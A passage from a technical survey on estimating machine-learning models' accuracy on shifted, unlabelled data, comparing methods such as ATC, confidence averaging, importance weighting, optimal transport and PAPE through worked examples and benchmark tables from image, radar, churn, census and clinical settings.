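The model is wrong on three of the ten source examples, so three source examples must score below the threshold. Any value between 70% and 80% works, such as 75%. Five of the ten target examples score below 75%, so the estimated target accuracy is 50%.

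ATC does not need to find out which predictions are wrong. In the source, it counts the correct prediction at 70% as an error and the wrong one at 80% as correct, and the two mistakes cancel. In general,

true accuracy − ATC estimate = (share of examples that are correct but below τ) − (share that are wrong but above τ).

The threshold is chosen so that this difference is zero on the source data. The estimate is also right on the target data if the two shares are equal there, even if both have changed.

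### Four other estimates

Average confidence estimates accuracy as the mean of the target scores, which is 76% in the example. The estimate is correct if the model is calibrated on the target.

Difference of confidences starts from the source accuracy and subtracts the fall in average confidence. The average score falls from 82.3% to 76%, so the estimate is 70% − 6.3% = 63.7%. This allows for a model that is overconfident, as long as it is equally overconfident on both datasets. (The formulas that Garg and colleagues print for these two methods confuse error with accuracy.)

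The agreement method requires a second model, trained on the same data with different random settings. It estimates the error rate as the share of target examples on which the two models disagree. It misses every mistake that both models make in the same way.

Reweighting can also use the scores. With "score above 75%" as the only slice, the model is right on 6 of the 7 source examples in the slice and 1 of the 3 outside it. Half the target examples are in the slice, so the estimated target accuracy is 0.5 × 6/7 + 0.5 × 1/3 = 59.5%.

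ATC's 50% is much lower, although it uses the same threshold. By the earlier formula for a single slice, reweighting predicts a change in accuracy of

(t − s) · (a₁ − a₀),

the change in the slice's share times the accuracy gap between examples inside and outside it. ATC predicts a change of t − s. In the example this is 20 points instead of 10.5. Since a₁ − a₀ is at most 1, ATC never predicts a smaller change than reweighting by the same slice, provided that the confident predictions are right more often.

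If accuracy at each level of confidence stays the same, reweighting by narrow bands of confidence is correct and ATC usually exaggerates the change in accuracy. But models often become more overconfident on unfamiliar data, as the BERT model trained on SNLI did, and accuracy then drops more than reweighting predicts. ATC's exaggeration can offset some of this error, which may help explain its good results on benchmarks.

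### The testbed

Garg and colleagues compared the methods on several kinds of shift. Some targets were test images from CIFAR and ImageNet, two standard collections of photographs, with 19 types of artificial corruption, such as noise or motion blur, at five strengths each. Other targets were newly collected photographs or sketches of the same classes. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, had three targets, including postal digits and house numbers.

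Four datasets came from WILDS, a collection of distribution shifts that occur in practice. They contain satellite images from later years and different regions, microscope images of cells from new experimental batches, Amazon reviews by new reviewers, and online comments from CivilComments.

The last group, BREEDS, merges ImageNet's classes into broader ones such as "dog". The models learned each class from only some of its subgroups, such as particular breeds. The target images showed either the same subgroups under the other ImageNet shifts or new subgroups.

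The image models were DenseNet-121 and either ResNet-50 or ResNet-18, the text models were versions of DistilBERT, and a small fully connected network classified the digits. The table gives the average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, after calibration. The results for images other than digits are for DenseNet-121. ATC uses the entropy score, and the BREEDS rows are averages over four datasets.

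| Target data | Reweighting | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Agreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, new photographs | 5.7 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 10.2 | 11.9 | 11.1 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet, new photographs and sketches | 6.5 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 10.1 | 8.5 | 7.9 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Digits | 16.0 | 14.8 | 14.6 | 24.4 | 3.5 |
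| Satellite images | 4.3 | 12.8 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Cells | 5.7 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| CivilComments | 10.8 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 16.7 | 7.1 |
| BREEDS, same subgroups | 13.5 | 12.9 | 12.4 | 12.5 | 6.6 |
| BREEDS, new subgroups | 26.8 | 26.0 | 25.4 | 24.2 | 11.7 |

ATC has the lowest error in every row, but its lead varies. According to the paper's summary, ATC's estimates are 2 to 4 times as accurate as those of earlier methods, but the best alternative had only 1.1 times ATC's error on the cells, about 1.4 times on the Amazon reviews and about 1.6 times on the satellite images. The table also omits the error from using the source accuracy unadjusted, so it doesn't show how much each method improved on that baseline.

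All the methods did badly on new subgroups. ATC was off by 12 points on average, and by 18 on one of the four datasets. A model may assign high confidence to wrong predictions about a breed it wasn't trained on, and the source data contains no pictures of that breed that could be used to detect the errors.

Labels from other shifts can improve the estimates from difference of confidences. Garg and colleagues fitted a straight line between these estimates and the true accuracies on labelled targets with the same subgroups, then applied it to the new subgroups. This cut the error from 22–30 points to 9–18. ATC, with the predicted class's probability as its score, had errors of 8–19 points without these extra labels and was more accurate on three of the four datasets.

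### The effect of calibration

For the results in the table, the researchers first calibrated each model on source data with a single temperature, as described earlier for BERT. Average confidence depends most on this calibration. On the corrupted ImageNet pictures, calibration reduced the error of average confidence from 24.6 to 8.5 points and the error of reweighting from 13.4 to 10.1 points.

ATC was more accurate without calibration than the other methods were with it. Calibration usually reduced ATC's error further, but it raised the entropy version's error on the corrupted ImageNet pictures from 2.6 to 4.9 points.

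With two classes, temperature scaling has no effect on ATC. It changes the scores but not their order, so the same examples stay below the threshold. With more than two classes, it can change the order.

Calibration on source data doesn't ensure calibration on the target. For the satellite images, average confidence was still off by 12.8 points, but this error had a standard deviation of 12.1 points across four training runs. With ResNet-50, the error was 5.0 points.

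### Reweighting without knowing what has changed

For the reweighting baseline, Garg and colleagues sorted examples into ten equal-width confidence bins and weighted each bin by its share of the target data divided by its share of the source data. They also tried 5 and 50 bins, and bins with equal numbers of examples, but ten equal-width bins worked best. They describe the baseline as Mandoline with one slice based on the model's confidence, and explain that they had no information about the axis along which the data had shifted.

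It therefore used even less information than the nine general slices for SNLI and MNLI, which also recorded the predicted class. If the model is well calibrated on the source, its accuracy in each bin is close to its average confidence there, so reweighting gives nearly the same result as averaging the confidence scores on the target. This explains why the first three columns of the table are so similar. All three methods assume that confidence means the same thing in the source and the target.

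The comparison doesn't show how well Mandoline would do with informed slices. In the CivilComments test, the targets differed in which of eight identities the comments mentioned. A user with identity labels could measure the model's accuracy on source comments that mention the same identity, and would probably estimate the target accuracy with an error well below 10.8 points. Mandoline's error was that low when it used these labels on milder shifts.

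For much of the testbed, however, better slices would not have helped. If no source photograph has motion blur or shows a particular breed of dog, a slice for that feature has no labelled examples to reweight. Any estimate for such targets has to extrapolate, and ATC does so by assuming that its errors above and below the threshold will still cancel.

### When the threshold carries over

Garg and colleagues study this assumption in a toy model with two features, illustrated here with invented numbers. The feature x₁ determines the label. It is spread evenly between 0.2 and 2.2 for positive examples and between −2.2 and −0.2 for negative ones. The feature x₂ is either 1 or −1 and usually has the same sign as the label. A classifier predicts "positive" if x₁ + x₂ is above zero, and its confidence grows with the sum's distance from zero.

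When x₂ has the right sign, the classifier is always correct and the sum is at least 1.2 away from zero. When x₂ has the wrong sign, the classifier is wrong if x₁ is less than 1 away from zero, as it is in 40% of these examples. If x₂ has the wrong sign in 10% of the source examples, the source error rate is 4%.

ATC then sets the threshold at a distance of 0.4. The only examples below it are the 40% of misleading examples with |x₁| between 0.6 and 1.4. The model classifies half of these correctly, but it misclassifies an equal number above the threshold, so the share of examples below the threshold equals the error rate. If 60% of the target examples are misleading, the true error rate and ATC's estimate both rise to 0.6 × 40% = 24%.

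Garg and colleagues prove that, in large samples, ATC correctly estimates the accuracy of any linear classifier in this setting that gives x₁ a positive weight. The result depends on only the share of misleading examples changing, while the distribution of x₁ within each group stays the same.

Reweighting by confidence can also be exact here, because accuracy at each confidence level doesn't change. It fails in the paper's plot because of the choice of bins. The plotted version used 100 bins with equal numbers of examples, but according to the appendix, reweighting recovers the true accuracy with more than five bins of equal width.

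Both methods fail if x₁ changes as well. Suppose that x₁ lies within 1.2 of zero in the target, and 60% of the examples are again misleading. The classifier is now wrong on 80% of the misleading examples, but only 60% of them are below the threshold. The true error rate is therefore 48%, while ATC estimates 36%. Reweighting with narrow bins does worse and estimates 30%, because it assumes that half of the misleading examples at low confidence are still classified correctly.

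### A repeat of the comparison in 2026

*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* compared many of the same methods, and some newer ones, on 18 image shifts. Its own method, FRAP, uses an outside model such as CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with text descriptions. FRAP combines the outside model's predictions with those of the evaluated model, giving more weight to the more confident one. It scores each example by how well the evaluated model's probabilities match the combination, then applies a threshold as in ATC.

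The table also includes a method based on optimal transport, which turns one distribution into another with the least total movement of probability mass. The errors are in percentage points, and the last column is the average over the four BREEDS datasets with new subgroups.

| Method | All 18 shifts | Digits | CIFAR-100 test set | BREEDS, new subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 13.8 | 6.9 | 13.1 | 22.6 |
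| Average confidence | 12.3 | 2.0 | 13.0 | 20.2 |
| Difference of confidences | 12.7 | 2.0 | 13.2 | 20.8 |
| Agreement | 14.9 | 25.1 | 11.7 | 18.4 |
| ATC with entropy | 8.5 | 13.8 | 13.2 | 8.5 |
| Transport with a threshold | 6.7 | 13.8 | 12.7 | 6.3 |
| FRAP with CLIP | 6.5 | 12.4 | 4.0 | 5.9 |

On average, ATC again did better than reweighting, most clearly on new subgroups. The reweighting baseline probably used confidence bins too, because its errors on the CIFAR datasets were within 0.1 points of the errors from average confidence.

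On the digits, the two methods ranked in the opposite order from before. Garg and colleagues had found an error of 14.8 points for average confidence and 3.5 for ATC on the same three targets, while the newer study found 2.0 for average confidence and 13.8 for ATC. The newer study used a different kind of network and evaluated it at several stages of training, so a method's rank on one model may be a poor guide to its rank on another, even with the same data.

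The CIFAR-100 column is odd for another reason. The target was the standard test set, which should have the same distribution as the training data, so reweighting, difference of confidences and ATC should all come within about a point of the true accuracy. They were off by 13 points. This may be because the models had seen the labelled source images during training, which would make the source accuracy too high and the threshold wrong. If so, FRAP leads on the CIFAR datasets partly because the outside model doesn't have this problem.

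The outside model, CLIP, improves FRAP's estimates. Replacing CLIP's predictions with random ones raised FRAP's average error from 6.5 to 8.1 points. Treating CLIP's predictions as the correct labels gave an error of 10.3, so combining the two models worked better than trusting CLIP alone. However, FRAP's advantage over the transport method was only 0.2 points.

### Radar over a rough sea

Confidence methods can fail badly when a model starts to predict one class too often. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, studied neural networks that distinguish ships and buoys from clutter, the radar echoes of the sea. They used 71 hourly recordings made off the Chinese coast over three days as sea conditions changed. They trained each of eight detectors on one recording and estimated its accuracy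 on the other 70.

Suppose half the echoes are targets and half are clutter. In rougher seas, the detector calls 80% of the echoes targets, with 90% confidence in every classification. Average confidence then gives an estimated error rate of 10%. But if half the echoes are still clutter, at least 30% of all echoes must be misclassified.

Zang and colleagues' transport method assumes that the class frequencies have not changed. It assigns labels to the detector's outputs in the training proportions, choosing the assignment with the lowest total penalty. The penalty for assigning an output to a class is 1 minus the probability that the detector gave that class. In the example, 70% of the echoes keep the detector's most probable label, with a penalty of 0.1 each, while the other 30% have to switch from target to clutter, with a penalty of 0.9 each. The estimated error rate is the average penalty,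 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 34%.

Average confidence is the same calculation without the restriction on class frequencies, so each output keeps its most probable label. Its estimated error rate is therefore never higher than the transport method's. A second version of the transport method replaces the average cost with a threshold, as ATC does for confidence.

The table gives the errors in percentage points for detectors with two and five classes. Zang and colleagues grouped the recordings by the detector's true error rate and weighted each group equally, so that many easy recordings could not obscure large mistakes on difficult ones.

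| Method | Two classes | Five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 32.2 | 38.3 |
| Reweighting by score bins | 32.0 | 36.0 |
| Difference of confidences | 31.5 | 35.1 |
| ATC with entropy | 27.1 | 31.4 |
| Transport | 3.8 | 9.5 |
| Transport with a threshold | 2.2 | 6.2 |

ATC was only slightly better than reweighting here, and both greatly underestimated the error rates of the worst detectors. These detectors' confidence scores stayed high despite many mistakes, so few fell below the threshold.

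The large advantage of the transport methods depends on stable class frequencies, whereas label shift assumes that they change. At the clinic in the previous section, infections became more common both after the new referral rule and during the epidemic. Using the source probabilities of infection for patients with and without a cough, the transport method would estimate an accuracy of about 64% in both cases, but the true values were 77.75% and 86%. The radar test suited the method better because the researchers expected the sea clutter to change much more than the class proportions.

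Leest and colleagues point out that most research on performance estimation makes strong assumptions about where a change comes from, but in practice the population and data quality can change together.

### Thresholds on language models' confidence

A confidence threshold can be less reliable on unfamiliar data. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) trains an additional component to predict whether a language model's answer is correct, so that a system can accept confident answers automatically. On new questions from familiar datasets, the model was right 81% of the time, and 95% of its answers with a score above 0.5 were correct. On six unfamiliar datasets, those figures fell to 65% and 88%.

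Reweighting with "score above 0.5" as a slice would wrongly assume that 95% of these answers were still correct. A threshold method can still estimate accuracy correctly despite such a decline, but only if the share of correct answers below the threshold changes to match. The figures for accepted answers don't show whether that happened.

Some models state their confidence in words or numbers. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Ferrer et al., 2026) tested this stated confidence on the grading of student answers. Four large models graded three datasets with accuracies of 72 to 79% and calibration errors of 8 to 20 percentage points. If a model's average confidence is used to estimate its accuracy, the estimate can't be off by more than the calibration error.

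For one of the models, GPT-OSS-120B, most stated confidences lay between 0.7 and 0.9, and fewer than 1% were below 0.6. Ferrer et al. therefore recommend choosing thresholds from the scores a model produces instead of an intuitive midpoint. ATC does this automatically, but it can have trouble when many answers have the same score. If 40% of the source answers have a stated confidence of 0.8 and 10% have a lower one, no threshold leaves exactly 25% of the answers below it. The analyst then has to break the ties at random or use a finer score, such as token probabilities.

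## Census and customer-churn data: when the same inputs come to have different outcomes

A music streaming service uses a model to predict which subscribers will cancel, or churn. One week, far more subscribers than usual have no listening activity in the data. They may have stopped listening, or the database join that matches subscribers to their listening events may have failed. If the identifiers in the two tables no longer match, the software may fill the gaps with zeros.

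Leest and colleagues use this case to show that the right way to estimate performance depends on what caused the change. Reweighting works if the subscribers have changed, but its estimate can be badly wrong if the database has changed.

### The same zeros from two causes

Suppose the model predicts churn for every user with zero recorded activity and for nobody else. In the source data, 10% of users have zero recorded activity. Of these, 60% churn, compared with 5% of other users. In the target data, 55% of users have zero recorded activity. Either many users have stopped listening, or the join has failed for a random half of all users, which would give 10% + 0.5 × 90% = 55%.

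| | Source | Target after a behaviour change | Target after a join failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users with zero recorded activity | 10% | 55% | 55% |
| Churn rate among them | 60% | 60% | 15% |
| Churn rate among other users | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Model's accuracy | 91.5% | 75.75% | 51% |
| Estimate from weighting | – | 75.75% | 75.75% |
| Estimate from optimal transport | – | 51% | 51% |

After a behaviour change, a user with zero activity is as likely to churn as before. This is a covariate shift, and weighting inactive users by 5.5 and active users by 0.5 gives the correct accuracy. After a join failure, 45 of every 55 users with zero recorded activity are still listening, and only 5% of those 45 churn. The model wrongly predicts that nearly all of them will churn, but the weighted accuracy estimate is still 75.75%, which is 24.75 points too high.

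The join failure hasn't changed anyone's behaviour, but the probability of churn given the *recorded* activity has fallen from 60% to 15%, so for the model this is a concept shift. The unlabelled data are identical in both cases, as in the examples Garg and colleagues used to show that accuracy is not identifiable without assumptions.

Optimal transport makes the opposite assumption, that the inputs have changed but the outcomes have not. It pairs target users with source users to minimise the total difference between their features, then gives each target user their partner's label. (The radar study in the previous section used transport instead to match a model's outputs to classes.) In the example, 45 of every 55 target users with zero activity are paired with active source users, so the estimated churn rate among the 55 is 15%. This estimate is correct after a join failure but not after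 a behaviour change.

Leest and colleagues tested both methods on public data from a streaming service, with a classifier that combines many decision trees. They sampled the less active users more often to imitate a behaviour change, and set the activity features to zero in a random half of the rows to imitate a join failure. The table gives the mean absolute errors in the estimated F1, on a scale from 0 to 1, over 30 random draws.

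| | Assuming no change | Weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour change | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Join failure | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

The weighted estimate was almost exact after the behaviour change. This was an easy test, because resampling users doesn't change the churn rate within each kind of user. After the join failure, the weighted estimate was worse than the unweighted one.

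When both changes occurred together, the best estimate was the unadjusted source F1. This may be because the changes partly offset each other, which an analyst can't count on. In the invented example, F1 rises from 0.59 in the source to 0.73 after the behaviour change, because there are more churners to find, and falls to 0.25 after the join failure, because most of the model's warnings are false.

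### Reproducing the fault on the labelled data

Leest and colleagues propose to treat the two causes separately. Their method has four steps:

1. Find out what has changed in the software. Logs can show whether each join succeeded, how old a stored table was, or which version of a program calculated a feature. The analyst compares these records between the source and the target.
2. Reproduce the fault in the source data. If half the joins fail in the target, the analyst deletes the joined features for a random half of the source users and fills the gaps as the live system does. The labels stay the same, because the fault doesn't affect who churns.
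3. Estimate importance weights from data that the fault has not affected. These can be other features, or the rows in which the join succeeded.
4. Run the model on the altered source data and calculate its weighted performance.

Suppose that 30% of the users in the example have really stopped listening and that the join also fails for a random half of all users. Then 65% have zero recorded activity, and ordinary weighting gives an accuracy estimate of 0.65 × 60% + 0.35 × 95% = 72.25%. The join log shows which rows failed, and 30% of the remaining users have zero activity. The analyst so gives inactive source users a weight of 0.30 / 0.10 = 3 and active ones a weight of 0.70 / 0.90 ≈ 0.78, and sets activity to zero for half the source users.

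| Group in the altered source data | Weighted share | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Really inactive | 30% | 60% |
| Active, but the join failed | 35% | 5% |
| Active, and the join succeeded | 35% | 95% |

The estimate is 18% + 1.75% + 33.25% = 53%, which is the true target accuracy.

This works only if the rows with successful joins are typical of all users. If the join failed mostly for new accounts, the remaining rows would contain too few new users, and the weights would be wrong. As with slices, users with the same values for the unaffected features must also be comparable in the source and the target.

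The analyst can use the same calculation to estimate how much a repair would help, by running the test again without the fault and comparing the two results. In the example, repairing the join would raise accuracy from 53% to 84.5%, a gain of 31.5 points. Without weights, the calculation would give the gain for the source population, 40.5 points.

Leest and colleagues describe procedures for six faults. In two, data is missing from a single field or a whole joined table. In another two, data is delayed, so the model gets an old snapshot of a user's activity or misses the most recent events. In the last two, a program starts converting the same raw data into different features, for example by assigning payment codes to the wrong payment types.

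### Results with simulated faults

They tested the method on the churn data, on records of loan defaults and taxi trips, and on twelve datasets from the collection introduced in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023). The populations already differed between source and target, and the researchers added the faults. The table gives the errors in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, when the fault was missing data. (The taxi model predicted durations, so it has no accuracy.)

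| Estimate | TableShift | Churn | Loan default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy without changes | 3.4 | 13.5 | 6.7 |
| Weighting on all features | 2.6 | 4.9 | 1.8 |
| Optimal transport | 5.8 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| Reproducing the fault, without weights | 2.7 | 12.3 | 5.6 |
| Weighting on unaffected data only | 2.5 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Reproducing the fault and weighting | 1.7 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

The combined method had the lowest error in each column. On the churn data, the weights accounted for most of the improvement. Even ordinary weighting removed almost two thirds of the error. The population had probably changed a lot between the two periods, while many of the simulated faults did less damage than erasing the activity of half the users.

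The F1 results were less consistent. When the churn model received outdated activity data, ordinary weighting raised the error from 11.4 to 17.0 points, while the combined method reduced it to 8.5. For loan defaults with missing data, the unadjusted source F1 was off by 2.9 points and the combined method's estimate by 3.4.

The researchers also introduced four faults at once and varied how many of them the analyst knew about. When the analyst could reproduce at least one of the four, the combined method was more accurate than ordinary weighting on every dataset and measure. Knowing about more faults reduced the error further.

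In a simulation of twelve weeks of monitoring, labels for the churn model took 37 days to arrive. In one week, a join failed for a substantial share of users, but repairing it would have brought little benefit, so the size of a fault is a poor guide to its importance. In week 8, the model's performance fell sharply, and the method did not detect it. The drop occurred even without the simulated faults, in a week when the churn rate almost doubled. Leest and colleagues don't know the cause. Users with the same recorded features may have become more likely to leave, a change that would not be visible in the weights or the logs.

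These experiments gave the method correct information about each fault it reproduced. They did not test what happens when an analyst misidentifies a fault. Real faults may also affect some users more than others or spread through several stages of processing. The results support separating the two causes when good logs exist, but it is still unclear how often operators will have such logs and interpret them correctly.

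### Recalibrating confidence for a new population

*Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of performance estimates on tabular data. It compares importance weighting with several methods that use the model's confidence, including a new one called PAPE (Probabilistic Adaptive Performance Estimation), and assumes that the relationship between inputs and outcomes has not changed.

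PAPE extends a simpler method, confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE). CBPE uses the labelled source data to learn how often examples with each score have a positive label. It then treats these frequencies as the probabilities that target examples with the same scores are positive. For accuracy, the CBPE estimate is the average confidence described earlier, computed after calibration.

The same probabilities can be used to estimate other measures, such as F1. Suppose three people have calibrated probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 of being employed, and the model predicts that the first two are employed and the third is not. The expected counts are 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6 true positives, 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 false positives and 0.2 false negatives. The estimated F1 is then 2 × 1.6 / (2 × 1.6 + 0.4 + 0.2) ≈ 0.84.

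CBPE gives wrong probabilities when the mix of people with the same score changes. Suppose half the source examples with a certain score are people under 25, 70% of whom have a job, and the other half are older people, 90% of whom do. CBPE assigns this score an 80% probability of having a job. If 90% of the target examples with this score are under 25, the correct probability is 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 90% = 72%.

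PAPE corrects this by using importance weights during calibration:

1. Train a classifier to distinguish source inputs from target inputs, and convert its probabilities into weights with the formula given earlier for classifier weights.
2. Fit a function that predicts the label from the model's score, giving each source example its weight.
3. Apply this function to the scores of the target examples.
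4. Calculate the expected accuracy, or another measure, from the resulting probabilities.

In the example, younger people get a weight of 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 and older people a weight of 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, which gives the correct 72%.

PAPE is closely related to ordinary weighting. If PAPE calibrated each score separately, both methods would use the same weighted source accuracy at each score. Ordinary weighting would average these accuracies by the scores' weighted shares in the source, and PAPE would average them by the scores' actual shares in the target. With exact weights and unlimited data, the two estimates would be equal. In practice, the weights are noisy, and PAPE avoids some of this noise because it takes the shares directly from the target data.

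Białek and colleagues prove that PAPE's error in estimating accuracy is at most its calibration error on the target. They also show that PAPE has no more variance than ordinary weighting when the distribution does not change. For that comparison, they treat the calibration function as known, but the analyst has to learn it from a limited number of labels.

### The census experiment

The experiment used American census data on five yes-or-no questions, such as whether a person has a job or a high income. For each question and each of the 50 states, the researchers trained five kinds of classifier on data from 2015. The labelled source data came from 2016, and the target data came from 2017 and 2018 in batches of 2,000 people. After excluding small datasets and models that did worse than chance, the researchers had 959 combinations of model and dataset, and 36,557 batches.

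They divided each error by the standard error of the model's performance on 2,000 random source examples. For a model with 80% accuracy, one standard error is about 0.9 percentage points. The table gives the results in these units. AUROC is the probability that the model scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. The last column uses the root mean square error, which gives more weight to large errors.

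| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | F1 | Accuracy, root mean square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source performance unchanged | 1.62 | 1.45 | 2.53 | 2.88 |
| Optimal transport | 2.10 | – | – | 4.31 |
| Thresholded confidence (ATC) | 1.58 | 1.90 | 2.97 | 2.79 |
| Difference of confidences | 1.13 | 1.37 | 2.56 | 1.80 |
| CBPE | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.03 | 1.75 |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.07 | 1.40 |
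| PAPE | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.28 |

PAPE had the lowest error in every column, but for accuracy its average lead over importance weighting was only 0.07 standard errors, or about 0.06 percentage points for a model that is right 80% of the time. The researchers report that PAPE's lead is statistically significant, but five models classified the same people in each batch, so the results are not independent. PAPE's lead over CBPE was larger when measured by root mean square error, which suggests that the weights mainly help prevent large errors.

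Accuracy measured on 2,000 people varies by chance, so an error of zero was never possible. According to Białek and colleagues, the unadjusted source accuracy would have had an average error of about 0.82 even if the model's performance had stayed the same. PAPE's error of 0.97 and importance weighting's 1.04 are close to that, so most of the changes in accuracy must have come from changes in the inputs, as both methods assume.

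ATC did very well on images, but here its estimates were hardly better than assuming that accuracy had stayed the same as on the source data. This fits the earlier observation that ATC exaggerates changes when accuracy at each level of confidence stays the same.

When performance had changed by less than two standard errors, the source accuracy was a good enough estimate. PAPE's advantage was clearest after large changes. The researchers left out Mandoline because it needs a user to specify what has changed, so the study can't show whether well-chosen slices would have done better than weights based on all the features.

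Białek and colleagues repeated the comparison on eight TableShift datasets, where the changes need not be covariate shifts. For accuracy, the average error was 2.11 standard errors with the unadjusted source accuracy, 1.59 with importance weighting and 1.52 with PAPE. The methods ranked similarly to the earlier comparison, but the best ones were much further from the error expected from chance alone. The labelled source data included examples from the shifted populations, which should have made the task easier.

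Three of the four authors work for NannyML, which sells software for monitoring models and presents the method to customers in its user documentation, *Probabilistic Adaptive Performance Estimation*. The authors compared PAPE with strong competitors and described the settings in detail, but they also chose the tests, so a replication by outsiders would be better evidence for PAPE's small lead.

Some of the same researchers got a different ranking on synthetic data. In *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025) found that average confidence often beat more complicated methods under covariate shift, but the ranking was "heavily case-dependent".

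PAPE does not solve the problem of the failed join. In the streaming example, the model's score depends only on recorded activity, so all users with zero activity get the same score. PAPE would learn from the source data that 60% of these users churn, and would estimate an accuracy of 75.75% whether or not the join had failed.

### How common concept shift is

Liu, Wang, Cui and Namkoong (2023) examined natural shifts in five tabular datasets in *On the need for a language describing distribution shifts*. They found that changes in the outcome given the inputs (concept shift) were the most common kind, although most research had concentrated on changes in the inputs (covariate shift). Their collection of shifts, WhyShift, was not a random sample, so we can't use it to estimate how often users should expect concept shift in practice. But their results do show that assuming covariate shift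 by default is unsafe for tabular data.

This seems to conflict with the census experiment, where methods that assume covariate shift did well, possibly because Białek and colleagues followed each state for only two years after the source data. The relation between people's characteristics and their jobs may change little in that time but differ more between states. KLIEP made larger errors in the earlier tests, where employment and income models from one state were applied to another. This fits the explanation, although poorly estimated weights could also have caused some of the errors.

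Concept shift is common partly because tables omit many variables that affect the outcome. Suppose that in every state, 90% of graduates and 60% of other people have a job. If 20% of people are graduates in one state and 50% in another, the employment rates are 66% and 75%. If the data include education, this difference is a covariate shift. If they include only age, it looks like a concept shift, because people of the same age have different employment rates in the two states.

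*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* reports a real example of this. The researchers trained an employment model on data from West Virginia that left out education. The model was 70% accurate there but 61% accurate in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. A new model trained with education included was 70% accurate in Maryland.

The missing column plays the same role as a property that a Mandoline user overlooks. An analyst would call this a missing slice if the property could have been measured, and concept shift if it could not. The difference matters because an analyst can sometimes add a column, but no column would reveal that employers have started to treat the same applicants differently.

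### Dividing a drop in performance once labels exist

Once some target labels arrive, an analyst can measure how much of a drop came from the inputs and how much from the outcomes. As described earlier, *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* does this by comparing performance on a set of inputs that the source and target share. It gives these shared inputs the distribution

s(x) ∝ pₛ(x) · pₜ(x) / (pₛ(x) + pₜ(x)),

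which is large only where both densities are large. To imitate this distribution, the analyst trains a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If q(x) is the classifier's probability that x comes from the target, and the two samples are equally large, then source examples get weights proportional to q(x) and target examples get weights proportional to 1 − q(x). Both lie between 0 and 1, so this calculation avoids the enormous weights that can arise when the source has to imitate the target itself.

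The analyst then compares four accuracies. In the streaming example, users with zero activity make up 22% of the shared distribution, which gives these figures:

| | Behaviour change | Join failure |
|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy | 91.5% | 91.5% |
| Source accuracy on shared inputs | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Target accuracy on shared inputs | 87.3% | 77.4% |
| Target accuracy | 75.75% | 51% |

Only the difference between the second and third rows measures the effect of changed outcomes. After the behaviour change, the method correctly attributes the whole drop to changed inputs. After the join failure, it attributes only 9.9 of the 40.5 points to changed outcomes.

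The earlier formula for cells divides the same drop differently, attributing 15.75 points to the changed mix of users and 24.75 to lower accuracy within the cells. Both calculations are correct, but the cell formula measures the change in outcomes on the target's own mix, where most users have zero activity, while the other measures it on the shared inputs, where few do. The cell formula is more useful for checking a reweighted estimate because its 24.75 points are the error of that estimate.

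Neither division identifies the cause. A single database fault produced the entire drop, but the first division attributes most of it to the inputs. An analyst who took this literally might collect more data on inactive users instead of repairing the join. Leest and colleagues similarly point out that such decompositions do not distinguish changes in the population from faults in the data.

In the example, a few labels can be enough to distinguish a behaviour change from a join failure. Of 20 labelled users with zero recorded activity, about 12 would have churned if behaviour had changed, and about 3 if the join had failed. Checking the join log could settle the question even sooner, without any labels.

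When the data are sound, dividing the drop in accuracy by cause can help an analyst choose a remedy. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* also tests an employment model trained only on people aged 25 or younger. Its accuracy in the general population was 66%, and the method attributed most of the drop to inputs that were rare or absent in the training data. Training on people of all ages raised the accuracy to 73%. In another version, the training data included older people, but too few of them. More of the drop then came from familiar but difficult inputs, and retraining with weights raised the accuracy from 69% to 80% without any new data.

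WhyShift's software automates this calculation, and *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) uses it to analyse a newer model for tabular data.

The method also works with a summary of the inputs, such as slices or a neural network's internal features. The researchers tested it on a network trained to make its features for older and newer satellite images hard to tell apart. Compared with a standard network, this one lost less accuracy to changes in the features but more to changes in the outcomes for the same features, and it was no more accurate overall.

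## Hospitals: predicting performance at a new site from its summary statistics

The methods described so far use individual examples from the target data. A hospital that wants to adopt a prediction model from elsewhere often can't share these, because of privacy rules or commercial interests. It can more easily share averages, such as its patients' mean age or the percentage with diabetes, and medical studies routinely publish such figures.

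Clinical models often do worse at a new site. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury* (2025), a review of models for intensive care, found that AUROC often fell by nearly 0.05 to 0.1 on patients from other sources. Only a third of the studies had tested their models on such patients, which is called external validation. External validation generally takes three or more years, according to *Feasibility and evaluation of a large-scale external validation approach for patient-level prediction* (Reps, Williams and colleagues, 2020).

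### Weights that reproduce published averages

El-Hay and Yanover (2022), in *Estimating Model Performance on External Samples from Their Limited Statistical Characteristics*, reweight the labelled source patients until their averages match those published for the target. Let zᵢ list patient i's values for the published statistics, such as 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 for one without, and let μ list the published averages. The weights must satisfy

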